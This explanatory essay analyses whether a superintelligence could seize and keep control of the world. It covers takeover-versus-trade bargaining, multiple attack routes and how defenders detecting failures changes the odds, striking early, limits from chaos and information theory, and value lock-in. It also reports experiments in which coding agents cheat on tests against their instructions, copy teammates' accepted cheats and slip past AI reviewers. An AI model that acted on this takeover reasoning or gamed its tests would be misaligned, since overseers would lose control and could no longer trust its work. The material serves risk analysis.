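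Other replies dispute the value of C. A second commenter expected AI systems to share almost no values with people, and so to find the best peaceful option worth close to nothing. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) repeats an informal argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung that the benefits of disempowering humanity seem very high, while a sufficiently superior system would find it easy and so would need few resources to do it. The answer depends on what the system wants. A system satisfied with modest resources can get nearly everything it wants by trade, but one that wants as much matter and energy as possible would count the wealth of an ordinary firm as almost nothing.

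C also depends on whether the system can trust people to keep a bargain. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) gives conditions for stable cooperation and argues that current AI development meets none of them. Even developers can't read an AI system's goals, the system has no reason to believe that people care about its welfare, and it has no remedy if they break their word. The paper also criticises models in which each side moves only once, as in the formula above, because in repeated dealings people could show that they are willing to cooperate.

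Even if the system prefers a bargain, it may demand a great deal. With W = 1 and F = 0, it will accept only offers worth at least *p*. A system with a 99% chance of winning would therefore demand at least 99% of the value of victory. If the two sides are dividing a fixed stock of resources, people would keep at most 1%. They could keep more if war would destroy much of the prize or if trade creates new wealth, but a stronger system could still insist on better terms for itself.

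The economist Thompson (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* about a superintelligence that has no rivals and that people cannot punish or escape. In Thompson's model, it never trades, but either steals everything at once, after which people produce less, or takes a regular share as a tax. Suppose it would gain 100 by stealing now and 10 a year afterwards, or 40 a year by taxing. It prefers the tax if it values next year's gains at more than two thirds of this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan, and therefore to tax people as a rational autocrat would instead of stealing everything at once.

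The model assumes that the system needs people to produce things. If it could run the mines itself and earn 60 a year after the theft, it would always steal, however patient it was. A ruler who taxes people who cannot leave or resist has already taken over. Thompson's result is about how such a ruler would treat its subjects, not how likely it was to gain control.

Barnett also argues from everyday life, where people are surrounded by others with different values who mostly don't try to take what they own. But courts and police are stronger than almost any individual, and in Thompson's model, too, people trade honestly when they can credibly punish theft. The comparison is much weaker for a system that no one can punish.

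Trade may also weaken human control. A commenter described AI systems that spread a new ideology so effective that people submit to them willingly, and Barnett conceded that the argument doesn't address cases where people hand over control peacefully. Barnett gives a good reason to doubt that every system able to take over would try. But a superintelligence that got 98% of what it wanted by trade would still have steered the world very successfully towards its values.

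### Necessary steps and alternative routes

In the earlier example of a plan with ten independent steps, raising each step's chance of success from 90% to 95% would raise the whole plan's chance to only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). For the whole plan to have a 95% chance, each step's chance would have to be about 99.5%.

Alternative routes, by contrast, raise the chance of success. If ten independent routes each have a 20% chance, all ten fail about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so at least one succeeds about 89% of the time. Each route could itself be a long plan, since ten steps with an 85% chance each give almost exactly 20%. Sotala uses this kind of reasoning against critics who object that takeover stories contain too many specific details. Each story may be unlikely, but only one has to happen. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) adds that the routes can also combine, as when a system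 that has gradually gained power later finds a way to become far stronger.

Both calculations assume independence, which is rarely realistic. The steps of a plan often depend on the same abilities, so a system that manages one difficult break-in will probably manage the next. If the ten steps always succeeded or failed together, the plan would work 95% of the time. But one step can also make another harder, for instance if buying many chips attracts attention. In the worst case, where no two steps ever fail together, the plan would work only half the time. The system may also be able to retry a step that fails. With two independent tries at each step, the plan would work about 98% of the time, provided that a failed first try does no harm.

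Routes are even less likely to be independent, because they share opponents. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people's defences are good enough to stop all ten routes, and that otherwise each route has a 40% chance of working. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is about 50%, compared with 89% if the routes were independent. Every route could also fail at once if the superintelligence is wrong about how people will react.

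If people notice a failed attempt, they may shut the system down before it can try another route. The table shows the effect when the system tries ten routes one after another and people stop it whenever they notice a failure. Each route has a 20% chance of success, and the routes are otherwise independent.

| Share of failures that people notice | Chance that the system eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
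| None | 89% |
| One in ten | 69% |
| Half | 33% |
| All | 20% |

Trying all the routes at once would avoid this sequence, but it would give people more chances to discover something before any route had worked. A single discovery could also cast suspicion on other systems. Carlsmith notes that copies of the same model are very likely to be alike in whether they are aligned with human aims, so catching one gives people good reason to suspect the rest. The link is weaker between systems that different companies have trained by different methods.

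The argument that a superintelligence could try many routes is therefore strongest where a failed attempt would set it back little and be hard to notice, as with some attempts to break into computers. The argument is weakest for open attacks. A single open attack might combine several methods, but the system cannot count on a second attack if failure of the first would end the contest.

### Acting early and waiting

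A system might try to take over before its chances are good. Suppose it has a 10% chance of succeeding now and would have a 60% chance in two years, but there is a 90% chance that its developer will replace it or a rival will act before then. Waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it does better by trying now. C is also low, because a system that expects to be replaced soon can't gain much by cooperating.

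Sotala calls one outcome of this logic "the wars of the desperate AIs". Many systems attack despite poor odds of success, because waiting could let a more capable system take control first, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An early attempt could also have a smaller aim, such as gaining more freedom to act and the ability to resist takeovers by stronger systems.

Humanity could lose control even if no single system could reliably take it, because many small chances can add up. If 100 systems each made an independent attempt with a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 87% of the time. People would probably learn from the early failures, which would lower the chances of later attempts.

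When each side fears the other, both are more likely to act early. People who expect an attack have reason to shut the system down sooner, which lowers C and gives the system more reason to attack. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible if the system loses nothing by attempting a takeover and both sides know it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that both sides might have an incentive to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

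Even a system that is confident of winning now may have reason to act quickly. Pimpale expects an actor to use the first workable advantage it gets, because competitors may catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a decisive advantage less likely than people often suppose. It mentions accusations that companies have trained models on the outputs of a competitor's system, which would let them copy some of its abilities and leave the competitor less time to use its lead.

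But actors don't always use such an opening. In the early Cold War, senior American officers argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a practical nuclear force. President Eisenhower was appalled by the number of people who would die, and the opportunity passed. In the formula's terms, the deaths made W too low. A superintelligence indifferent to human deaths would lack that reason for restraint, though it might still want to avoid destroying things it could use.

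Waiting makes sense when the system's chances are rising faster than the risk of losing its opportunity. If the chance of success would rise from 10% to 12% over the next month, and the risk of shutdown in that month is 5%, waiting gives an overall chance of 11.4%, compared with 10% for acting now. Waiting is never better in Saklakov's model, but only because an attempt there is as certain to succeed on the first day as on any other.

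Much of the increase in a system's advantage could come from people. If companies and governments keep giving AI systems wider permissions, as Stix and colleagues expect, a system that waits gains access without taking any risk. But people can also improve their defences in that time, and Carlsmith hopes that weaker AI systems will help. The system's chances rise only if its access and abilities grow faster than those defences.

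## Limits on prediction and control from mathematics and physics

The calculations above took a plan's chance of success as given. That chance depends partly on how well an agent can predict and control its surroundings, and mathematics and physics limit this for every agent, however intelligent. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the state of everything at one instant, and so knew both the past and the future with certainty. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that no superintelligence could do this, because parts of the world are chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so prediction fails after a limited time.

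### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) analyzes a simplified pinball machine. Three discs with a radius of 2 cm stand at the corners of a triangle, with 5 cm gaps between them. The ball bounces from disc to disc without friction, and the player wants to keep it between the discs as long as possible.

Suppose the player's aim is off by a tiny distance. Because the disc is curved, the ball meets its surface at a slightly different angle, and the bounce doubles that difference. The ball then crosses the gap, and the error widens all the way. For a disc of radius R and a gap of length L, the result is

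new error ≥ (2L ÷ R) × old error = 5 × old error

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce, and faster if the ball strikes a disc off-centre. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces (5¹² is about 244 million). That is more than the radius of a disc, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. The player can't do much better than this, because under quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

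More precise equipment extends predictions only slightly. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a micrometre can predict its path for about eight bounces. Placing it a thousand times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds only about four more. A superintelligence with excellent cameras and machine tools might therefore predict the ninth bounce better than a person could, but neither could predict the fifteenth.

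Heninger's essay describes how professional pinball players score very highly by avoiding the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, so they don't need to predict what would happen in the chaotic part. This suggests that a strategy can work consistently without such predictions, although Heninger concludes that it can't. The 12-bounce limit is real, but it limits the score only if the player has to send the ball among the discs.

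Some facts about a chaotic system also stay predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but the average rainfall for each month is well known. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems, however, the averages change unpredictably too. They show that single neurons can behave chaotically, and they think this probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely. They say that nobody yet knows how far chaos in neurons affects what a person does. Experiments on persuasion and forecasting are a more direct test of the limits on manipulation and prediction.

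### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

In pinball, each thousandfold improvement in precision lets us predict four more bounces, so without quantum mechanics there would be no final limit. The atmosphere may have a limit even without quantum mechanics. Small errors there grow faster than large ones, because an error in a single storm cloud can spread within hours while an error in a large weather system takes days to grow. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first added a week, the next half a week, the next a quarter of a week, and so on, the total would never exceed two weeks. This finite limit is the strict meaning of the "butterfly effect", and meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasts of particular weather at about two weeks.

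Recent work with machine-learning models has challenged that figure. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a forecasting model trained on decades of weather records. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. This cut the average error ten days ahead by 86%, although the adjustments were no larger than typical errors in measuring the atmosphere. For 61 of the starting times, they repeated the work with more precise arithmetic and a longer period, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

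So the model can follow the real weather for almost four weeks from some starting states. But Vonich and Hakim found these states by using the weather that the forecasts were meant to predict, and they have no way to find them in advance.

It is also unclear whether the adjustments fixed errors in the measurements or made up for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design, the error four days ahead fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts about as much. In another test, they kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. The gap between the two models' improvements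 then shrank from 64% to 10%, which suggests that part of the original correction was specific to GraphCast and part was a better description of the atmosphere.

More fundamentally, these models lack the error growth that is supposed to limit prediction. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four AI weather models that produce many possible forecasts from one starting point. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of the smallest errors poorly. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps,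 it showed something much more like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days.

On this account, AI models forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions without tracking them. The 27.5-day result might mean that the model is easier to predict than the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small errors may affect large weather systems less than meteorologists thought, which would make the atmosphere itself predictable for a month at large scales. The question is open, but no one could forecast a particular storm a year ahead under either explanation.

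The history of this research also shows the risk of declaring limits too early. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an older estimate that forecasting the weather purely from past records would take about 10³⁰ years of data. Today's AI models do it with about 40 years' worth, because they learn general patterns from the records, whereas the older method searched them for a near-identical day.

### Steering without long forecasts

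An agent can often get what it wants without predicting far ahead. In May 1944, the Allied commanders could not know what the weather over the English Channel would be in early June. They prepared for several possible dates, postponed the Normandy landings by a day when forecasters warned of a storm, and went ahead when the forecasters saw a break in it. Because their plan allowed for delay, they needed a forecast only a day or two ahead.

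The second way to deal with the problem is feedback, or measuring what has happened and correcting course. A person balancing a broom on one hand cannot predict where it will be in a minute, but can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand. *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, a paper on controlling chaos, has the motto "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control."

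Chaotic systems can even be easier to influence than others, because small changes have large effects. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke worked out a method that uses this sensitivity. As *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains, a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating paths. A system exactly on one of these paths would follow it forever, but the slightest deviation carries it away. The controller waits until the system comes close to the desired path, then holds it there with small pushes.

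A standard example is a number x between 0 and 1 that changes at each step by the rule

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

With r = 3.9, x jumps around chaotically. It would stay at 0.7436 if it landed there exactly, but a small deviation from that value grows 1.9-fold at each step. An error of 0.001 would spread over much of the range within about ten steps. If the controller sees that x is 0.001 too high and raises r to 3.91 for one step, the error falls to about 0.000002 instead of growing to 0.0019. Changing r by about 0.25% is enough, provided the controller checks again at the next step.

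If the controller can make only small pushes, it has to wait for x to come close to the target, which may take a hundred steps or more. *Existence of Unpredictable Solutions and Chaos* (2016) describes this delay in a simulation of the same rule. The basic method also keeps a system on a path that the system could already follow, so the controller can't use it to move the system to an arbitrary state.

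Feedback needs sensors to detect a deviation, actuators strong enough to correct it, and a response fast enough to act before it grows too large to correct. In the example, if the controller reacts four steps late, the error is 13 times as large and correcting it takes a push about 13 times as strong. With all three, feedback can work even in very disorderly systems. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies it to turbulent flow along a wall, where action at the wall reduces drag without forecasting the path of each eddy.

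A superintelligence would think quickly, but to steer a country by feedback it would also need sensors and actuators, meaning ways to find out what people were doing and to change it, such as cameras and police, or money and persuasion. A system that already ran much of the economy would have both, but one still hiding from its owners would have few of either, and every correction might give it away.

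Feedback also doesn't help when a mistake can't be corrected. If a superintelligence attacked openly and failed, and people shut it down, it would learn what went wrong too late to try again. Its plan would have to work the first time, so it would depend on prediction. Chaos would hamper the defenders' predictions just as much, so it would not make the stronger side the weaker one. But it would leave part of the result to luck, which matters a great deal for the claim that a superintelligence would win reliably.

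### A response for every disturbance

A controller with good sensors can still fail if it has too few ways to respond. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made this a law of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His short version is "only variety can destroy variety", where variety means the number of different possibilities (*An Introduction to Cybernetics*, 1956, quoted by the Cybernetics Society).

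In a simple example, a random disturbance turns a dial to one of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and a regulator has to return it to 0. A regulator that can turn the dial by any number of positions always succeeds, but one that can only leave it alone or turn it back by four sometimes fails. If it turns the dial back by four from positions 4, 5, 6 and 7, the dial can still end up at 0, 1, 2 or 3. No rule for choosing between the two responses can reduce the eight possible positions to fewer than four.

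Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula. With variety measured in bits (the logarithm to base 2 of the number of possibilities),

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety left in the outcome, V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, and V(R) is the variety of the responses. K is the variety that passive "buffering" removes before the regulator acts. For the dial, the variety left is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2 bits, or four positions. If a spring pulled the dial from every odd position to the even one below it, K would be 1, and the same two responses could then bring the dial to one of two positions.

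Under the law, a controller needs a separate response to each disturbance only if a single response would give results that differ in ways it cares about. Eight billion people can upset a plan in more ways than anyone could list, but a controller may not need a separate response to each. A flood wall keeps a town dry in every flood lower than the wall. A government that controls the only road into a valley does not need a separate answer to every plan that people in the valley might make. An agent can also reduce the variety of disturbances in advance, as prison guards do by locking doors.

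The law therefore makes some goals much more demanding than others. Stopping people from building a rival AI system might take only a few broad measures, such as controlling the supply of advanced chips. Deciding how each person spends the day would take an enormous number of responses, although a superintelligence running as millions of copies would have more responses available than any human government.

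The same limit applies to people trying to contain a superintelligence. They have to counter whatever it tries, including methods they haven't thought of, and it may be able to invent new methods faster than they can prepare specific defences. They, too, do best with measures that work against many attacks at once, such as keeping the system off the internet or being able to cut its power.

### What a bit of information is worth

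A large set of responses is little use to a controller that can't tell which one the situation calls for. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a theorem about how much a controller gains by looking. They measure disorder by entropy, which is the uncertainty about a system's state in bits. A coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a dial that is equally likely to be in any of eight positions has three. They compare "open-loop" control, which acts without measuring the system, with "closed-loop" control, which measures first:

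disorder removed ≤ most that open-loop control can remove + information gathered

Each bit of information about the system therefore allows the controller to remove at most one extra bit of disorder.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and a controller can flip it or leave it. If the controller doesn't look, it can't make the position more certain, because flipping a random switch leaves it random. If it looks first, it gains one bit of information and can flip the switch only when it sees a 1. The switch then always ends at 0, which removes one bit of disorder.

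A less reliable sensor leaves more uncertainty about the switch's final position. If the reading is right 90% of the time, it carries about 0.53 bits of information. The controller then gets the switch to 0 in 90% of cases, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. It has removed 0.53 bits, which exactly equals the information in the reading.

The theorem sets a maximum, and a controller may remove much less disorder than its information would allow. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, describes a game in which a computer secretly picks a string of five zeros and ones. If the player enters the same string, the computer changes it to five zeros. Otherwise the string stays as it was. A player who sees all five digits can remove all five bits of disorder, but one who sees only two digits, and so has two bits of information, removes less than 0.4 bits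 because the guess is still usually wrong.

The theorem also explains why feedback works much better than prediction against chaos. Touchette and Lloyd applied it to the method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke. If errors grow by a factor *g* at each step, a controller needs at least log₂ *g* bits of new information per step to stop the errors from growing. For the number x in the earlier example, where *g* is 1.9, the minimum is about 0.93 bits per step.

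In Heninger's pinball game, errors grow at least fivefold with each bounce, so predicting or controlling the ball takes at least about 2.3 bits of information per bounce. A player who wants to predict 12 bounces needs about 28 bits at the start, which means knowing the ball's position to the width of an atom. A controller that could measure and nudge the ball at every bounce would need the same information, but only a little at a time. An ordinary camera could supply it, and the controller could keep control for far more than 12 bounces.

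Force can sometimes take the place of information. Noise-cancelling headphones have to measure a sound to produce the opposite wave, but earplugs reduce noise without measuring it. Similarly, Maxwell's demon is an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules into one half of a box by opening and closing a door. *Do-Divergence* calculates that the demon needs at least one bit of information for each molecule. A piston can push all the gas into one half of the box without any information about individual molecules, but this takes energy and gives off heat.

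As a limit on superintelligence, the theorem has two weaknesses. It covers only one round of measuring and acting, and *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for many rounds "very weak". It also concerns disorder, which is different from success. *Goal directed optimisation requires information*, a 2026 extension of the theorem, gives the example of someone who has to go out suitably equipped for the weather when there is an even chance of rain. A person who always stays at home always fails, which is a perfectly predictable result that requires no knowledge of the weather. Because open-loop control can remove all the disorder in this way, the original theorem can't show that someone who succeeds 99% of the time must have known whether it was raining. The extension can show this because it measures how far the results are from the goal.

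How much a superintelligence would need to know therefore depends on its goals. If it only wanted to ensure that nobody could interfere with it, it might succeed by force while knowing little about particular people. To get eight billion people to live in a certain way, it would have to learn a great deal about them and keep that knowledge up to date.

### Problems that are too hard to compute

Even an agent with complete information may be unable to work out the best thing to do. Genewein and colleagues' list of limits on superintelligence includes computational complexity, which is how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

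One example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and adding one more town multiplies the number by 20. There are better methods than checking every route, but the time they need in the worst case still grows exponentially. Most computer scientists expect that no method is fast in every case. Nobody has proved this, and it is part of the open question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

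Programs can quickly find a route through thousands of towns that is only a few per cent longer than the shortest, which is usually good enough for a delivery company. Genewein and colleagues point out more generally that complexity limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions often work well with far less computation. A plan for taking control would likewise only have to be good enough to beat the opponents.

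Some of the limits are assumptions that may be false. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time in the worst case.

Complexity is a more serious obstacle when someone has chosen a problem because it is hard. Encryption is the main example. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and if the cipher is well designed, an attacker without the key can't do much better than trying them one by one. Approximation doesn't help, because a nearly correct key won't decrypt the message.

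Logic also sets limits. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, and no consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can prove every truth about numbers. These results also concern what works in every case, so an agent may still be able to answer a question about the particular program or problem it faces.

### Energy, distance and the limits of limits

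By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that erased a single bit for each possible 256-bit key would need more than a trillion times the energy that the Sun will give off in its lifetime. A computer that erased almost nothing could in principle avoid this energy use, and a quantum computer would need only about 3 × 10³⁸ steps to search the keys. But at a billion billion steps a second, one quantum computer would still take about ten trillion years.

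This limit is very firm, but it rules out only one way of reading the message. An attacker might still find a flaw in the cipher, steal the key from its owner's phone, or pay someone who already has the message.

Landauer's principle leaves a great deal of room for ordinary thinking. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits every second at the theoretical minimum energy per bit. Genewein and colleagues also list Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation and the Bekenstein bound on how much information a region of space can hold. Both are so far beyond any existing computer that they are almost irrelevant to the next few centuries.

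The speed of light would constrain a superintelligence sooner. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth. That is less than a person's reaction time, so the delay would hardly slow a superintelligence in dealing with people. But a chip running at a billion cycles a second completes 67 million cycles in that time. A superintelligence spread across several continents therefore could not think at full speed as a single mind, and its parts would have to do much of their work separately.

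Genewein and colleagues list more ordinary limits, such as experiments that cannot be sped up. These are likely to matter far more in practice than the ultimate limits of computation, but they are harder to quantify.

They concede that such limits don't easily settle whether a particular feat, including taking over the world, is possible. The theorems concern exact tasks, such as following a pinball's path or trying every key, whereas a takeover is a loosely defined goal that an agent could pursue in many ways. All these limits would also apply to the agent's human opponents. To show that a superintelligence would fail, one would have to find an unavoidable step at which people already perform almost as well as possible.

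## Whether control and values would last

A superintelligence that gained control of the world would still have to keep that control and go on getting what it values, and over long periods even small risks add up. A ruler with a 0.1% chance of losing power each year has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000. To rule for much longer, it would have to keep lowering that yearly risk.

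Human rulers have never secured lasting control. They die, their successors want different things, and inventions, rebellions and foreign enemies disrupt what they leave behind. The argument for lasting AI control is that an AI system could avoid most of these causes of change.

### Values in storage

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make that case at length in *AGI and Lock-in*. The philosopher William MacAskill restates it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), with the example of a world government that wants to make its constitution permanent. The government trains an AI system to enforce the constitution, gives it authority over all military and police robots, and stores copies of it in several places. The systems that do the daily work will learn and change, so the government reloads the original from storage to check that their goals have stayed the same.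 MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the US Constitution. A superintelligence that ruled on its own behalf could use the same method to preserve its own values.

The method depends on keeping the stored copies intact, which is easy with digital data. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a piece of information and goes by the majority. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong together is

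3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

so the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Real memory is far more reliable than this. In an online discussion, Finnveden takes a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per bit per day, a figure for ordinary computer memory, and assumes that the computer resets every bit to the majority value once a day. At that rate, a system of ten trillion bits with no spare copies would pick up about 150 errors a day. With three copies of each bit, it would have one error in about 400,000 years, and with five copies, one in about eight million billion years.

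MacAskill adds reasons to expect fewer shocks from outside. A digital ruler doesn't age. It could design its subjects to approve of its rule, so it wouldn't need to watch them. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything there is to discover, no invention can upset the balance of power, and a ruler of the whole world has no foreign rivals. A ruler wouldn't need all these advantages at the start, because it could use ten years of security to become secure for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

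With this doubling, ten stages would cover about 10,000 years and twenty would cover about ten million. If each stage had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of survival would be about 60% over ten stages and 36% over twenty. If the risk also halved from each stage to the next, the chance of lasting forever would be about 90%. MacAskill gives reasons for expecting the risks to fall but doesn't estimate how fast.

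Lock-in is also a weaker condition than reliable steering. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in once most of the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run is gone. Two rival AI systems, each too well defended for the other to attack, could therefore lock in a stalemate that neither aimed for.

### Copies that fail together

The three-copy calculation works because the errors are independent. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from a flaw that all three copies share. The majority is then wrong about 0.5% of the time, and a thousand copies would do no better, since they would all share the flaw. Voting protects against independent faults such as a failing disk, but not against a mistake that was in the stored file from the beginning or an argument that misleads every copy in the same way.

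An intact file doesn't guarantee constant behaviour either. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compares the values four AI models showed in multiple-choice answers with those they showed as agents on matching tasks, and reports "strikingly divergent value tendencies". In the experiments in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents tended to break their instructions more often as a session went on. They readily dropped instructions that went against security or privacy but mostly held to those two values, although one of the three models drifted away from privacy. This mildly supports the case that lock-in would last, because a ruler would be trying to preserve its own strongest values.

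Copies can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them separate sessions of a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass. Agents were instructed not to cheat the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test required.

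Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' work. When the file held only honest work, 4% cheated, but when it showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% did. Rejecting the cheats only partly protected against this. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

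Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where honest agents posted warnings, the share of agents that cheated reached only 12%.

Contagion of this kind can make a majority vote less reliable than a single agent working alone. Suppose three agents each cheat 7% of the time. If they decide independently, the majority cheats about 1.4% of the time. But if one agent's cheat appears as accepted before the others decide, and each of them copies it 94% of the time, the majority cheats nearly 20% of the time. Copies that check one another would therefore have to reach their verdicts before seeing each other's.

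Vaid's agents resemble copies of a superintelligence in one important way. Sessions of the same model had identical weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the same rule, yet they behaved differently depending on what they had seen. Genewein and colleagues consider large collectives of agents one possible route to superintelligence, and influence between agents would matter a great deal in such a system. The resemblance is otherwise weak. The agents were much less capable, and they broke a rule that people had given them, whereas a superintelligence's copies would be guarding their own values. Every honest solution also failed the test, so a teammate's cheat may have spread partly because it was the only method that worked.

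Not every model copied the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that agents built on small models could induce cheating in stronger ones, so greater ability does not in itself protect a model. The habit faded when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. On a new problem, 39% of these fresh agents cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had not. That supports the idea of reloading an original from storage, but a ruler that kept starting afresh would also lose most of what it had learned about the world.

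### Trusting a successor

A superintelligence could protect its values by never changing, but then it would never become more capable. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, predicts that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), arguing that a more capable successor would threaten the system that made it for the same reasons that a superintelligence might threaten people.

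Salib imagines an AI system whose developers reward it for making paperclips. It makes them by bending metal, and in training it comes to value the bending itself. It then builds a more capable successor and trains it with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster, and comes to value casting. The developers would call this an improvement, but by the first system's values, the successor would be wasting metal. The first system could not copy its own goals into the successor, because they are spread across billions of numbers that the first system cannot interpret.

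Even an exact copy of a system could become its rival. If the system's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy would need the metal for its own use. Salib expects self-centred goals like this to be common, since training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself.

A change in values would also be hard to reverse. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib points out that a successor with new goals would want to keep them. The check therefore has to come from outside the successor, and the stored original is meant to provide it. But the original would then be judging a more capable system that has a reason to deceive it, much as people would be with a superintelligence.

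Errors can also build up over many generations of AI systems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a rule that each system refuses to help build a successor unless the successor will follow the same rule, and predicts that this would be harder to maintain than good behaviour in a single system. If each handover has a 99% chance of preserving the original values, the values have a 37% chance of surviving 100 handovers. At 99.9% per handover, the chance is 90%. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index" that would have to stay below a threshold as a system repeatedly improves itself. The index would need to compare each version with the first, because comparing it only with the previous version could miss a long series of small changes.

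Salib predicts that AI systems, given the choice, would stop improving themselves at roughly the human level until they had solved this problem. The problem would be less of an obstacle to a superintelligence already in control. Salib expects superhuman systems to find a solution before people do, and a ruler without rivals could spend centuries testing a single successor. It could also upgrade only the speed of its hardware, although Salib suspects that a large enough increase might alter its goals. The danger is greatest early on, when a rival might overtake a ruler that did not improve itself.

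### When a better theory discards the goal

A system can keep its goal word for word and still lose track of what the words refer to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. When it adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell which states of the world it prefers.

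De Blanc proposes solving this by matching the states of the old model with those of the new one, so that each model predicts the other's behaviour as closely as possible. In a small test, an agent has the goal of standing at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions, then learns that the corridor has five. The program matched the old right-hand end with the new one, so the goal carried over as most people would expect. But de Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

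Many goals would probably survive a change of theory easily. Physicists kept using thermometers after they adopted quantum mechanics, because the new theory agrees with the old one about ordinary warm objects. It is harder to apply an old concept to cases that never came up before. A system that wants to protect human beings might have to decide whether a digital copy of a person's mind counts as a human being. Copies of the system might disagree, and a majority vote would settle the dispute without showing which answer was faithful to the original value.

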